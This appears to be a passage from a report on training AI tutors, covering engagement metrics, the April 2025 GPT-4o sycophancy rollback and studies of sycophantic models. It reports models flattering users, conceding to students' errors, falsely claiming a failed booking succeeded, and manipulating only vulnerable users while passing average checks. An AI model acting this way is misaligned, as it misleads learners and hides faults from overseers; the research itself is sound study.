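The rule did not improve the test results. Students free to move on answered 0.11 more questions correctly on the practised topic than on the other one, which is a rough measure of what the session taught them. The mastery rule changed this difference by −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so it is unlikely to have doubled the benefit of practice even though it nearly doubled the number of practice questions. One reason might be that students held back by the rule had less time for the second exercise, but the rule also made no difference to the test questions on the first exercise, where students had more practice.

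Students may have reached three correct answers by guessing or by getting used to one type of problem, as may have happened in Rohrer and Taylor's experiment.

### Longer on each question

Unlike the mastery rule, the AI tutor slowed students down. On the first exercise, students who were free to move on completed about one fewer question with the tutor but spent 1.6 minutes longer. Dividing the average time by the average number of questions gives about 2.5 minutes per question with the tutor and 1.7 without. Under the mastery rule, the figures were about 2.4 and 1.6.

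FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* presents the extra time per question as a sign that students were more engaged. Much of that time probably went to the tutor's step-by-step explanations after mistakes. But some may have been spent waiting, because the website was slow early in the week and students with the tutor exchanged more messages with it. The tutor appeared to help more on days when the website was faster.

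The tutor added about as much time per question with the mastery rule as without it, but showed a sign of improving learning only with the rule. Among students under the rule, 40.2% of those with the tutor answered the test question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The difference (3.1 points because of rounding) is not quite significant (p = 0.065). Students who were free to move on showed no such gain. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the rule gave students a reason to understand the tutor's help, since they would have to solve the next question themselves.

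The tutor's benefit also looked larger during practice than a week later. Among students under the mastery rule who made a mistake, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right. Khan Academy judges changes to Khanmigo by a similar measure. The practice and week-later figures cover different students and questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to check gains on the next problem against a later test.

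Engagement and learning can rise together. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a study of software that adapted the order of problems to each student. Students who got the adapted order scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam with no devices, though they had not completed more problems or moved to harder ones. The article attributes nearly all of the gain to more time on task, more attempts and better use of the chatbot. The study varied the order of problems, not engagement, so the adapted order could have raised engagement and learning separately. Still, the contrast with the mastery rule suggests that extra time helps more when well-chosen problems hold students' attention than when a rule keeps them from leaving.

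### How effort feels with an AI tutor

Students might also avoid tutors that make them work because they find the work unpleasant. News Anyway reports on a University of Cambridge experiment with 149 students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. The researchers gave them problems that were deliberately harder than anything in their courses and randomly assigned them to a human tutor, Khanmigo Lite (a version of Khanmigo) or web search without AI features. Both kinds of tutor were meant to guide students without giving them the answers.

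After two 20-minute rounds, 5.8% of the students with a human tutor felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with Khanmigo Lite and 32% of those searching the web. If the groups were of similar size, these are about 3, 10 and 16 students, so the two tutored groups differed by about seven students. Students with Khanmigo Lite also said they had pushed themselves harder than those with a human tutor. Students found the problems easier in the second round than in the first, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with a human tutor, 0.16 with Khanmigo Lite and 0.15 with web search.

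The reported results do not include a test of what students could later do without help. The students with Khanmigo Lite might have learned more because they worked harder, as in the active classes at Harvard, or the human tutors might have removed obstacles that Khanmigo Lite did not. Megan Ennion, who led the study, thinks a chatbot is worse than a teacher at noticing confusion and frustration. Stress didn't obviously put students off difficult work, since the kind of help they received didn't affect whether they later chose easier or harder problems. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether they would have chosen to use Khanmigo Lite again.

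### Minutes, messages and return visits as a training signal

Students have to use a tutor to learn from it, so a developer might train it to raise engagement. But each common measure of engagement can also rise for reasons that don't involve learning.

| Measure | Rises when the student is practising | Rises when she is confused | Rises when she depends on the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | She works through more problems | She is stuck on one problem | She won't start a problem without it |
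| Messages | She explains her steps and asks why | She sends one wrong answer after another | She asks for every next step |
| Return visits | She wants to learn a new topic | The last explanation didn't help | She can't do her homework alone |

In the Turkish trial, students with the hint-giving tutor spent more time using it and sent more messages than those with the answer-giving tutor, but they did no better on the exam than classmates without AI. If developers rewarded a tutor for long conversations, as Chai Research did with its social chatbots, training could favour a tutor that asks unnecessary questions or delays useful hints.

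Engagement data also come disproportionately from the students who need help least. In the Stanford trials, students who used the AI tutor without human support tended to be higher achieving and were less likely to receive special education services than those who never used it. Training the tutor on these students' minutes of use would fit it to the students it already reaches.

Successful teaching can reduce engagement. A pupil who sends a tutor ten messages on Monday about expanding −4(x − 3) may send none on Friday because she has learned how to do it. Something similar happened in the Khanmigo trial. By its final term, 40% of the students in the analysis were no longer scheduled for remedial lessons, which students generally left once their scores had improved enough. Their leaving lowered average use of Khanmigo, and a developer counting return visits would have recorded many of the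 programme's successes as lost users.

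## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and users' liking for agreement

The best-documented case of a developer adding users' ratings to a training signal involves ChatGPT, a general chatbot rather than a tutor. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. A sycophantic tutor might agree with a pupil that −4 times −3 is −12. OpenAI described the episode in two posts, and researchers have since tested how much people like agreement and how it affects their judgement.

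### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

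OpenAI says that ChatGPT's "primary reward signal" had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the update's changes together weakened its influence. Adding a new signal can weaken the primary signal's influence even if the primary signal itself stays the same. For example, if the primary signal counts for 80% of a reply's score and a new signal takes a quarter of the total, shrinking the existing signals proportionally, the primary signal's share falls to 60%. These figures are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real weights or said what the primary signal measures.

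In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. It published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much the data contributed.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) write in *Invisible Saboteurs* that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new signal, but OpenAI had blamed a combination of changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He also thought this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. That is uncertain, because OpenAI wrote in its first post that it already taught its models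 with signals such as thumbs ratings.

### Favourable user tests and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on test questions, had experienced staff try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users. The model did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some staff said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks measured it.

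OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has not published the results of the user test, so the size of users' preference is unknown. The test was also poorly suited to detecting the model's excessive agreement, because it measured users' approval and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win approval. A company that trained a tutor on pupils' ratings and then used ratings to check the result would have the same difficulty.

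On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI's staff changed its hidden instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Under the company's revised release process, problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if user tests look good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try the model, and let volunteers test some models early. It did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs ratings.

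### People who received affirming advice

Several experiments have since compared affirming models with less affirming ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

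The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in a dispute and read an AI reply that either sided with them or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed their answers, in points on scales of up to 7.

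| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the model that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They called the two models "objective" or "fair" about equally often. However, the experiments measured people's intentions, not whether they apologised.

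The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In the experiment on people's own conflicts, the non-sycophantic model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have preferred support to condemnation, and a balanced reply might have done much better.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic model or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic model scored 0.54 SD higher for emotional support and 0.73 SD higher for making people feel valued, but an insignificant 0.07 SD higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A developer who asked users only about information would have seen almost no preference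 for the sycophantic model, though a general rating might have shown a large one.

In another study, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic model, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without knowing which was which. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

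Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic model consistently found their conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one, and increasingly felt that it understood them. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with them. They hadn't tired of the flattery after three weeks, whereas OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily depends on people eventually doing so.

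### Limits to the liking for flattery

More flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and the default had no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

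Each of 200 people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the assistants. They rated the accurate assistant lower than the others for both respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. Neither sycophantic assistant scored reliably higher than the default, but with about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed a small difference.

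The default assistant may already have been so flattering that more flattery would have done little to raise its ratings. On three sets of two-option questions, it chose the option that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, whereas an assistant that ignored the user's view would average about 50%. A developer who trained on these ratings would have had a reason to avoid the accurate assistant, but not to make the default more flattering.

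A second experiment by Naveed and Fain was more like tutoring. In it, 198 people wrote emails on their own, asked one of the four assistants for feedback at least twice, and revised the emails themselves. Their scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality didn't differ reliably between assistants. People using the accurate assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those using the mildly sycophantic one. A language model scored the emails, and the scores measure only assisted performance, since nobody later wrote an email without help. The task may also have been too easy for the quality of feedback to matter.

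Some users dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what people wrote online about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some said its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others lost motivation and doubted their work after realising that their confidence rested on flattery. Some users welcomed the affirmation, including one who described themselves as a mental health professional. People who post about sycophancy have noticed it, so they may differ from those who rate replies without noticing it.

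Cheng and colleagues think preferences may shift once people can see that a model is flattering them. A pupil might discover this weeks after giving the tutor a thumbs-up, when her marked exam shows that −4 times −3 is 12, not the −12 the tutor had accepted.

### Models trained on simulated users' ratings

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown what training can do when ratings reward the wrong replies. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model, and repeated the training after each new round of conversations.

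In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost never shown most of them.

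In conversations that resembled therapy, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer looking at average behaviour would have missed the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

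The booking failure closely resembles a tutor approving a wrong step, since in both cases the person giving the rating can't see the error. But Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad replies, so their experiments don't show how often real people reward them.

Later evidence from real preferences suggests a weaker liking for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public datasets of replies that people had compared. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites an analysis of four datasets that found preferred replies were slightly more likely to be sycophantic.

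This makes it less likely that ratings simply teach flattery. Agreeing with a pupil who has the right answer is good teaching, and a preference for it does no harm. Ordinary preference data may favour agreeing with mistakes only slightly, although training can magnify a slight preference.

### Models that give in to a student's mistake

Studies of students' mistakes mostly test what models do, not what students learn. *Check My Work?* (2025) used simple prompts that imitated how students might address a chatbot. The prompts substantially changed how often models answered correctly, in a way consistent with sycophancy. More capable models tended to be less affected.

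*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. In each dialogue, a simulated student stated a common misconception, the tutor replied, the student pushed back, and the tutor replied again. The student might claim that her notes support her, plead with the tutor not to tell her she is wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced terms that don't apply at her level. The study scored only the tutor's last reply. The table shows how often each tutor gave in.

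| What the student did | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor to spare her feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Used advanced terms out of place | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The tutors gave in 14.1% of the time across 4,529 replies in six subjects. With GPT-5.2, how confident the student sounded made little difference when she appealed to her notes or her feelings.

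The true rate in these dialogues may be higher. The same two models judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 passed all its own, including 322 that the researchers counted as sycophantic. The researchers reviewed the 530 cases in which the judges disagreed and ruled 520 sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 sycophantic. If that share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23%, though a sample of 98 is too small for a precise estimate.

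Real students will not always press as hard, so neither figure predicts how often a tutor gives in during an ordinary lesson. Kasneci and Kasneci used general models, not commercial tutoring products, and they neither asked students to rate the replies nor tested what students learned. They describe the results as a warning sign before release, not as evidence of harm to learning.

### Students who debugged with an agreeable chatbot

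The experiment by Bo and colleagues comes closest to a test on learners. They gave 24 undergraduates two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and 10 to 15 minutes to improve each one with a chatbot. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received information about the student's likely misconceptions. The sycophantic one also had instructions to validate the student's beliefs.

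With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully corrected program's score. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which is not distinguishable from zero. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the other.

Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The ratings therefore gave no reason to choose or avoid the sycophantic chatbot. The researchers had chosen a sample size of 24, enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller preference in either direction.

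The effect on what students believed is less clear. Before and after each task, they judged whether 12 statements about the program were true and rated how sure they were, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their confidence-weighted accuracy was an estimated 22 points lower after using the sycophantic chatbot, although the gap varied with how much they normally used AI. The number of statements they judged correctly did not differ reliably (p = 0.62), so the sycophantic chatbot seems to have affected mainly how confident students were in right and wrong ideas. The quiz covered the program they had just worked on, so it doesn't show whether they could have debugged another one alone.

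The researchers had students write down their own ideas about the errors before using a chatbot. In earlier pilot sessions, students who just asked what was wrong with the code gave the sycophantic chatbot little to agree with, and the two chatbots behaved alike. So sycophancy may matter less when students simply ask for the answer, as many did with GPT Base in Turkey. A tutor that gives hints asks students to state their reasoning, so it has more chances both to correct mistakes and to approve them.

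### Praise and correction together

Learners may accept correction well if the tutor is kind. In an example from Bo and colleagues, their less sycophantic chatbot calls the student's suggestion a great idea before correcting its misconceptions. Students rated this chatbot as highly as the sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain also instructed their accurate assistant to be respectful, but its ratings fell.

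One explanation is that praise softened the correction. Another is that students expect a chatbot to correct their code, whereas people discussing a four-day week may not think they have made a mistake. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its agreement with users, so they can't tell which change lowered the ratings. A developer would want to know which, because changing a tutor's tone doesn't make it less accurate.

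Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that strong correction can make some learners less engaged or persistent, and they cite a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi which found that feedback can harm performance. They therefore don't count a reply as sycophantic just because it is warm or cautious. They count it as sycophantic only if the tutor endorses the student's misconception, or is vague about whether it is wrong, after the student has pressed for agreement.

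The fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues did not show how much the Socratic tutor's praise contributed to its high ratings. To separate the effects of praise and correction, researchers would need to compare four tutors that differ only in whether they correct wrong steps and whether they praise the pupil. They would collect ratings straight after the lesson and give an unaided test a week later. If pupils rated a kind correction as highly as a kind but false "yes, −12 is right", developers could make the tutor's feedback honest without lowering its ratings. If pupils preferred the false "yes", changing the tone would not be enough to make their ratings a safe training signal.

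## Training a tutor on ratings and the alternatives

Some developers of AI tutors already intend to train on students' opinions. *TeachLM* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned on real tutoring conversations. Its team calls reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, "a natural next step" and aims to collect student feedback on the models through the learning platform Polygence. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a system that learns which style of answer each student prefers from the student's choices between two answers. A language model played the students. The researchers warn that the preferred style may not be the one that best supports learning, and they advise developers of real tutors to combine preferences with measures of learning.

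Two short calculations show how strongly the effect of such training depends on the correlation between ratings and learning.

### Choosing the best-rated of 16 replies

The simplest way to use ratings is best-of-n sampling. The tutor drafts several replies to the same message, a reward model predicts how learners would rate each one, and the learner sees only the highest-scoring draft. Suppose the tutor drafts 16 replies, the reward model predicts ratings perfectly, and ratings and learning are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the two have a straight-line relation with even scatter around it.

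If ratings follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of 16 drafts is on average 1.77 SD above the mean rating. If ratings and learning have a correlation of r, a reply rated 1 SD above the mean teaches, on average, r SD more than the mean, so the highest-rated draft has an expected learning advantage of r × 1.77 SD. The multiplier is 1.03 for 4 drafts and 2.51 for 100.

| Correlation between ratings and learning | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
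|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | +0.44 SD | +0.76 SD | +1.08 SD |
| 0.1 | +0.10 SD | +0.18 SD | +0.25 SD |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.21 SD | −0.35 SD | −0.50 SD |

The value 0.43 is Cohen's average for professors, 0.1 is close to the later estimate that corrects for small studies, and 0 is close to the estimate that also controls for prior knowledge. The value −0.2 is a made-up example of a misleading rating.

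The SDs in the table measure how much one tutor's possible replies differ in their effect on learning, and these differences are far smaller than those in pupils' ability. Suppose the replies a tutor could give at one moment have an SD of 2 percentage points in their effect on the pupil's chance of later solving a similar equation alone. Choosing the best-rated of 16 replies then raises that chance by 1.5 points when r is 0.43 and lowers it by 0.7 points when r is −0.2. A pupil gets hundreds of replies in a year, so small effects could add up.

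Real reward models predict ratings imperfectly, which further weakens the link between their scores and learning. If the model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with learners' ratings, the ratings have a correlation of 0.1 with learning, and the model's errors are unrelated to learning, then the scores have a correlation of 0.06 with learning. The advantage from choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts falls from 0.18 SD to 0.11 SD.

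The developer's own figures would greatly overstate the improvement in learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out what happens when a score equals the true value plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The share of the apparent gain that is real equals r squared, where r is the correlation between the score and the true value. With an r of 0.43, only 18% of the improvement on the developer's chart would be an improvement in learning. Noise of this kind never turns a gain into a loss, so training on ratings would reduce learning only if the correlation were negative or the relation changed during training.

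### Training with a penalty for change

Preference training usually changes the tutor itself instead of filtering its drafts. To keep the tutor from changing too much, developers subtract a penalty from its reward that grows as it moves away from its original behaviour. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the trained and original tutors' probabilities of giving each reply.

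A tutor that maximises its average rating minus this penalty ends up with the original probability of each reply multiplied by *e*^(rating ÷ penalty), scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Comparing two kinds of reply, such as answers and hints, gives a simple formula:

new odds = old odds × *e*^(rating difference ÷ penalty)

The odds are the tutor's probability of giving an answer divided by its probability of giving a hint. The rating difference is how much higher learners rate the answer than the hint. The penalty is the weight, in rating units, that the developer puts on staying close to the original tutor, so a smaller penalty allows more change. The number *e* is about 2.718.

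In an invented example, a tutor gives the answer 20% of the time and a hint otherwise, so the odds of giving the answer are 0.25 before training. Learners rate answers 4.0 stars on average and hints 3.5, a difference of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds by *e*^1, or 2.72, which raises them to 0.68 and the share of answers to about 40%. With a penalty of 0.1, it multiplies the odds by *e*^5, or 148, and the share rises to about 97%. In the same example, a hint raises a learner's chance of solving the next equation alone by 10 percentage points, and copying an answer lowers it by 4.

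| Penalty | Share of replies that give the answer | Average rating | Average effect on the pupil's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 3.60 | +7.2 points |
| 1 | 29% | 3.65 | +5.9 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.70 | +4.3 points |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3.99 | −3.6 points |

The average rating rises in every row while the benefit shrinks and finally becomes a loss. A larger penalty slows the change but can't reverse it. The formula would favour hints just as strongly if learners preferred them. If they rated hints 0.5 stars higher, as Asher's participants did with whole sessions of questioning, the share of answers would fall from 20% to about 8% with a penalty of 0.5 and to about 0.2% with a penalty of 0.1.

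The two penalties in the example are realistic. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor with a penalty of 0.1 and describe 0.5 as a common value. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the tutor directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. On such pairs, a rating difference of 0.5 means that learners choose the answer over the hint about 62% of the time. By the formula, with a penalty of 0.1, that modest majority would produce a tutor that almost always gives the answer. If learners chose the answer in 70% of pairs, the tutor would give it 58% of the time with a penalty of 0.5 and 99.9% of the time with 0.1. Real training only approximates these results, partly because developers stop before the tutor reaches them.

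### When the reward model stops working

The calculations so far take learners' ratings as known, but a reward model learns them from a limited sample. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of this. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced them with the judgements of a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those judgements. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

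The gold score rose and then fell, while the small models' own scores kept rising. Machine learning researchers call this over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in the gold score with the formula d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d reaches α ÷ 2β and falls to zero at twice that value. A gain that peaked at 16 drafts would be gone at about 4,200.

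The main reason a reward model overrates some replies may be that optimisation produces replies unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. A tutor's reward model could do the same with praise. Pupils might like a solution with one "well done" and be irritated by one with "well done" after every line, but the model might give the second its top score.

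Over-optimisation also appears when developers train directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, and that correcting for reply length did not solve the problem.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would therefore raise the achievable gain by about a fifth, provided that every comparison is relevant to the question. They also conclude that training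 resembles using noisy preferences to choose among random draws from a bell curve, which supports using the best-of-16 calculation as a rough guide. Their theoretical ceiling is 1.92 SD for a model that departs from the original as much as picking the best of 16 drafts does, which is close to the 1.77 SD from that calculation.

These results concern how well a reward model matches the people who rate. Gao and colleagues point out that raters may also choose replies that only appear to be what they want, a problem they left out of their experiments. For example, a pupil may like a worked solution but learn nothing from it. Remedies for over-optimisation can't solve this problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends using several reward models instead of one, but if they all learned from the same pupils, they would all score the worked solution highly.

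### Professors, tutors and single replies

The correlations of 0.43 and 0.1 come from professors, and they describe which of several teachers students rated higher. Training on ratings requires a different correlation, between the ratings and the effects of alternative replies that one tutor could give to the same pupil at the same moment. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

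| Tutor | Reply | Rating | Effect on a later unaided question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Hint | 4.0 | +10 points |
| Accurate | Answer | 4.5 | +6 points |
| Error-prone | Hint | 3.0 | +4 points |
| Error-prone | Answer | 3.5 | 0 |

If each tutor gives hints and answers equally often, the accurate one has the higher average rating (4.25 against 3.25) and the larger average effect (8 points against 2), so a school that chose by ratings would pick the better tutor. Within each tutor, though, students learn less from the higher-rated reply, so training either tutor on its ratings would make it worse. Across all four replies, the correlation between ratings and effects is about 0.5, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem.

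Ratings could also correlate more strongly with learning across a tutor's replies than across professors. Professors of the same course tend to be competent, but a tutor's drafts may include one that is garbled or answers the wrong question, and pupils can recognise those.

Possibly nobody has measured how ratings of individual replies correlate with learning. Niousha and colleagues had ratings of single hints but no test scores to compare them with. Northcutt and colleagues have student ratings from 2,139 AI sessions and learning gains for the same tutors, but each tutor is one observation, and only 12 tutors covered both sections of the test. With 12 observations, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and it would still compare tutors rather than replies.

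A company with enough pupils could directly measure how ratings relate to learning. It would randomly give either a hint or an answer to pupils who make a given mistake, ask them to rate the reply, and later give them a similar question without help. One reply probably has a small effect, so the company would need many pupils. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% correct, it would need about 9,800 for each kind of reply. That is a lot for a university experiment, but a product with millions of users could reach that number quickly.

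### Engagement and inconsistent preferences

Developers who train on engagement instead of ratings similarly assume that people use more of what is good for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines this assumption with a mathematical model of online platforms. Its introductory example is a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

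In the model, a user has two sides. One is impulsive and consumes the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough. The other is thoughtful, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. Four numbers determine how a session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful side, while she still has a use for more.
- W is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in that time.
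- q is the chance, after each item, that she still has a use for the next one.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive side to continue.

A user who wants to stop can't always do so, because the impulsive side may carry on. The average session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items, and its average benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). If the benefit would be negative, the thoughtful side stays away. The results below use invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1, and each item is one of the tutor's replies.

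| Tutor | q | p | Replies per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stays useful for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As tempting as possible before she stops coming | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

If sessions grow from five replies to six, a developer who measures only their length can't tell whether the tutor stayed useful for longer or became more tempting. A tutor might become more tempting by ending each reply with a joke or an easy question the pupil doesn't need. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if temptation is all the developer can change, the amount of it that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. Any further increase makes the user quit, so session length rises steadily and then collapses.

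Temptation can also be beneficial if more tempting replies are more valuable. Suppose v rises by 0.8 times p. In the same example, the benefit would increase from 2.5 to 3.5 as sessions grew from five replies to six, then fall to zero at about eleven. Engagement would be a sound training signal up to six replies but misleading after that.

The model is purely theoretical and fits tutors imperfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users know on average what a visit is worth to them, which limits the damage since they can quit. Pupils might not quit a poor tutor, because they often misjudge what they have learned and some have to use the tutor in class. A pupil's thoughtful side may also want only to finish her homework rather than learn. Her impulsive choice is often to ask for the answer and leave, which shortens the session.

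### Signals other than raw ratings

Developers who don't want to train a tutor to maximise ratings need another training signal. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, describes a trade-off between signals that arrive after every reply, which are easy to train on but also easy for the tutor to exploit, and later outcomes, which are closer to learning but noisy. The table compares five options, with rough estimates of their cost and delay.

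| Option | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success on the next answer, plus a rubric for good teaching | Computing time and a set of past dialogues | Seconds | The tutor can score higher by asking easier questions |
| Experts' ratings of replies | Many paid hours from experienced teachers | Days or weeks | Experts judge the teaching, not what the pupil learned |
| Success on the first question of the next topic | A platform with topics in a fixed order | Minutes or hours | One right or wrong answer has to account for a whole conversation |
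| Learners' ratings after an unaided test | A test and a survey | As long as the developer waits to give the test | The pupil can't know how she would have done with another tutor |
| Learners' ratings as a minimum | Almost none if the product already collects ratings | Seconds | It needs one of the other signals to maximise |

### Predicting the pupil's next answer

Scarlatos and colleagues tried the least resource-intensive of these on mathematics dialogues. For each point in a dialogue, they collected possible tutor replies from a human tutor and three language models. LLMKT, a model they used as a simulated student, predicted the chance that the student would answer the next question correctly after each reply. GPT-4o then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on a rubric with criteria such as identifying the mistake and withholding the answer. The researchers averaged the predicted chance with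 the rubric score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They used two replies as a training pair when their combined scores differed by more than 0.1.

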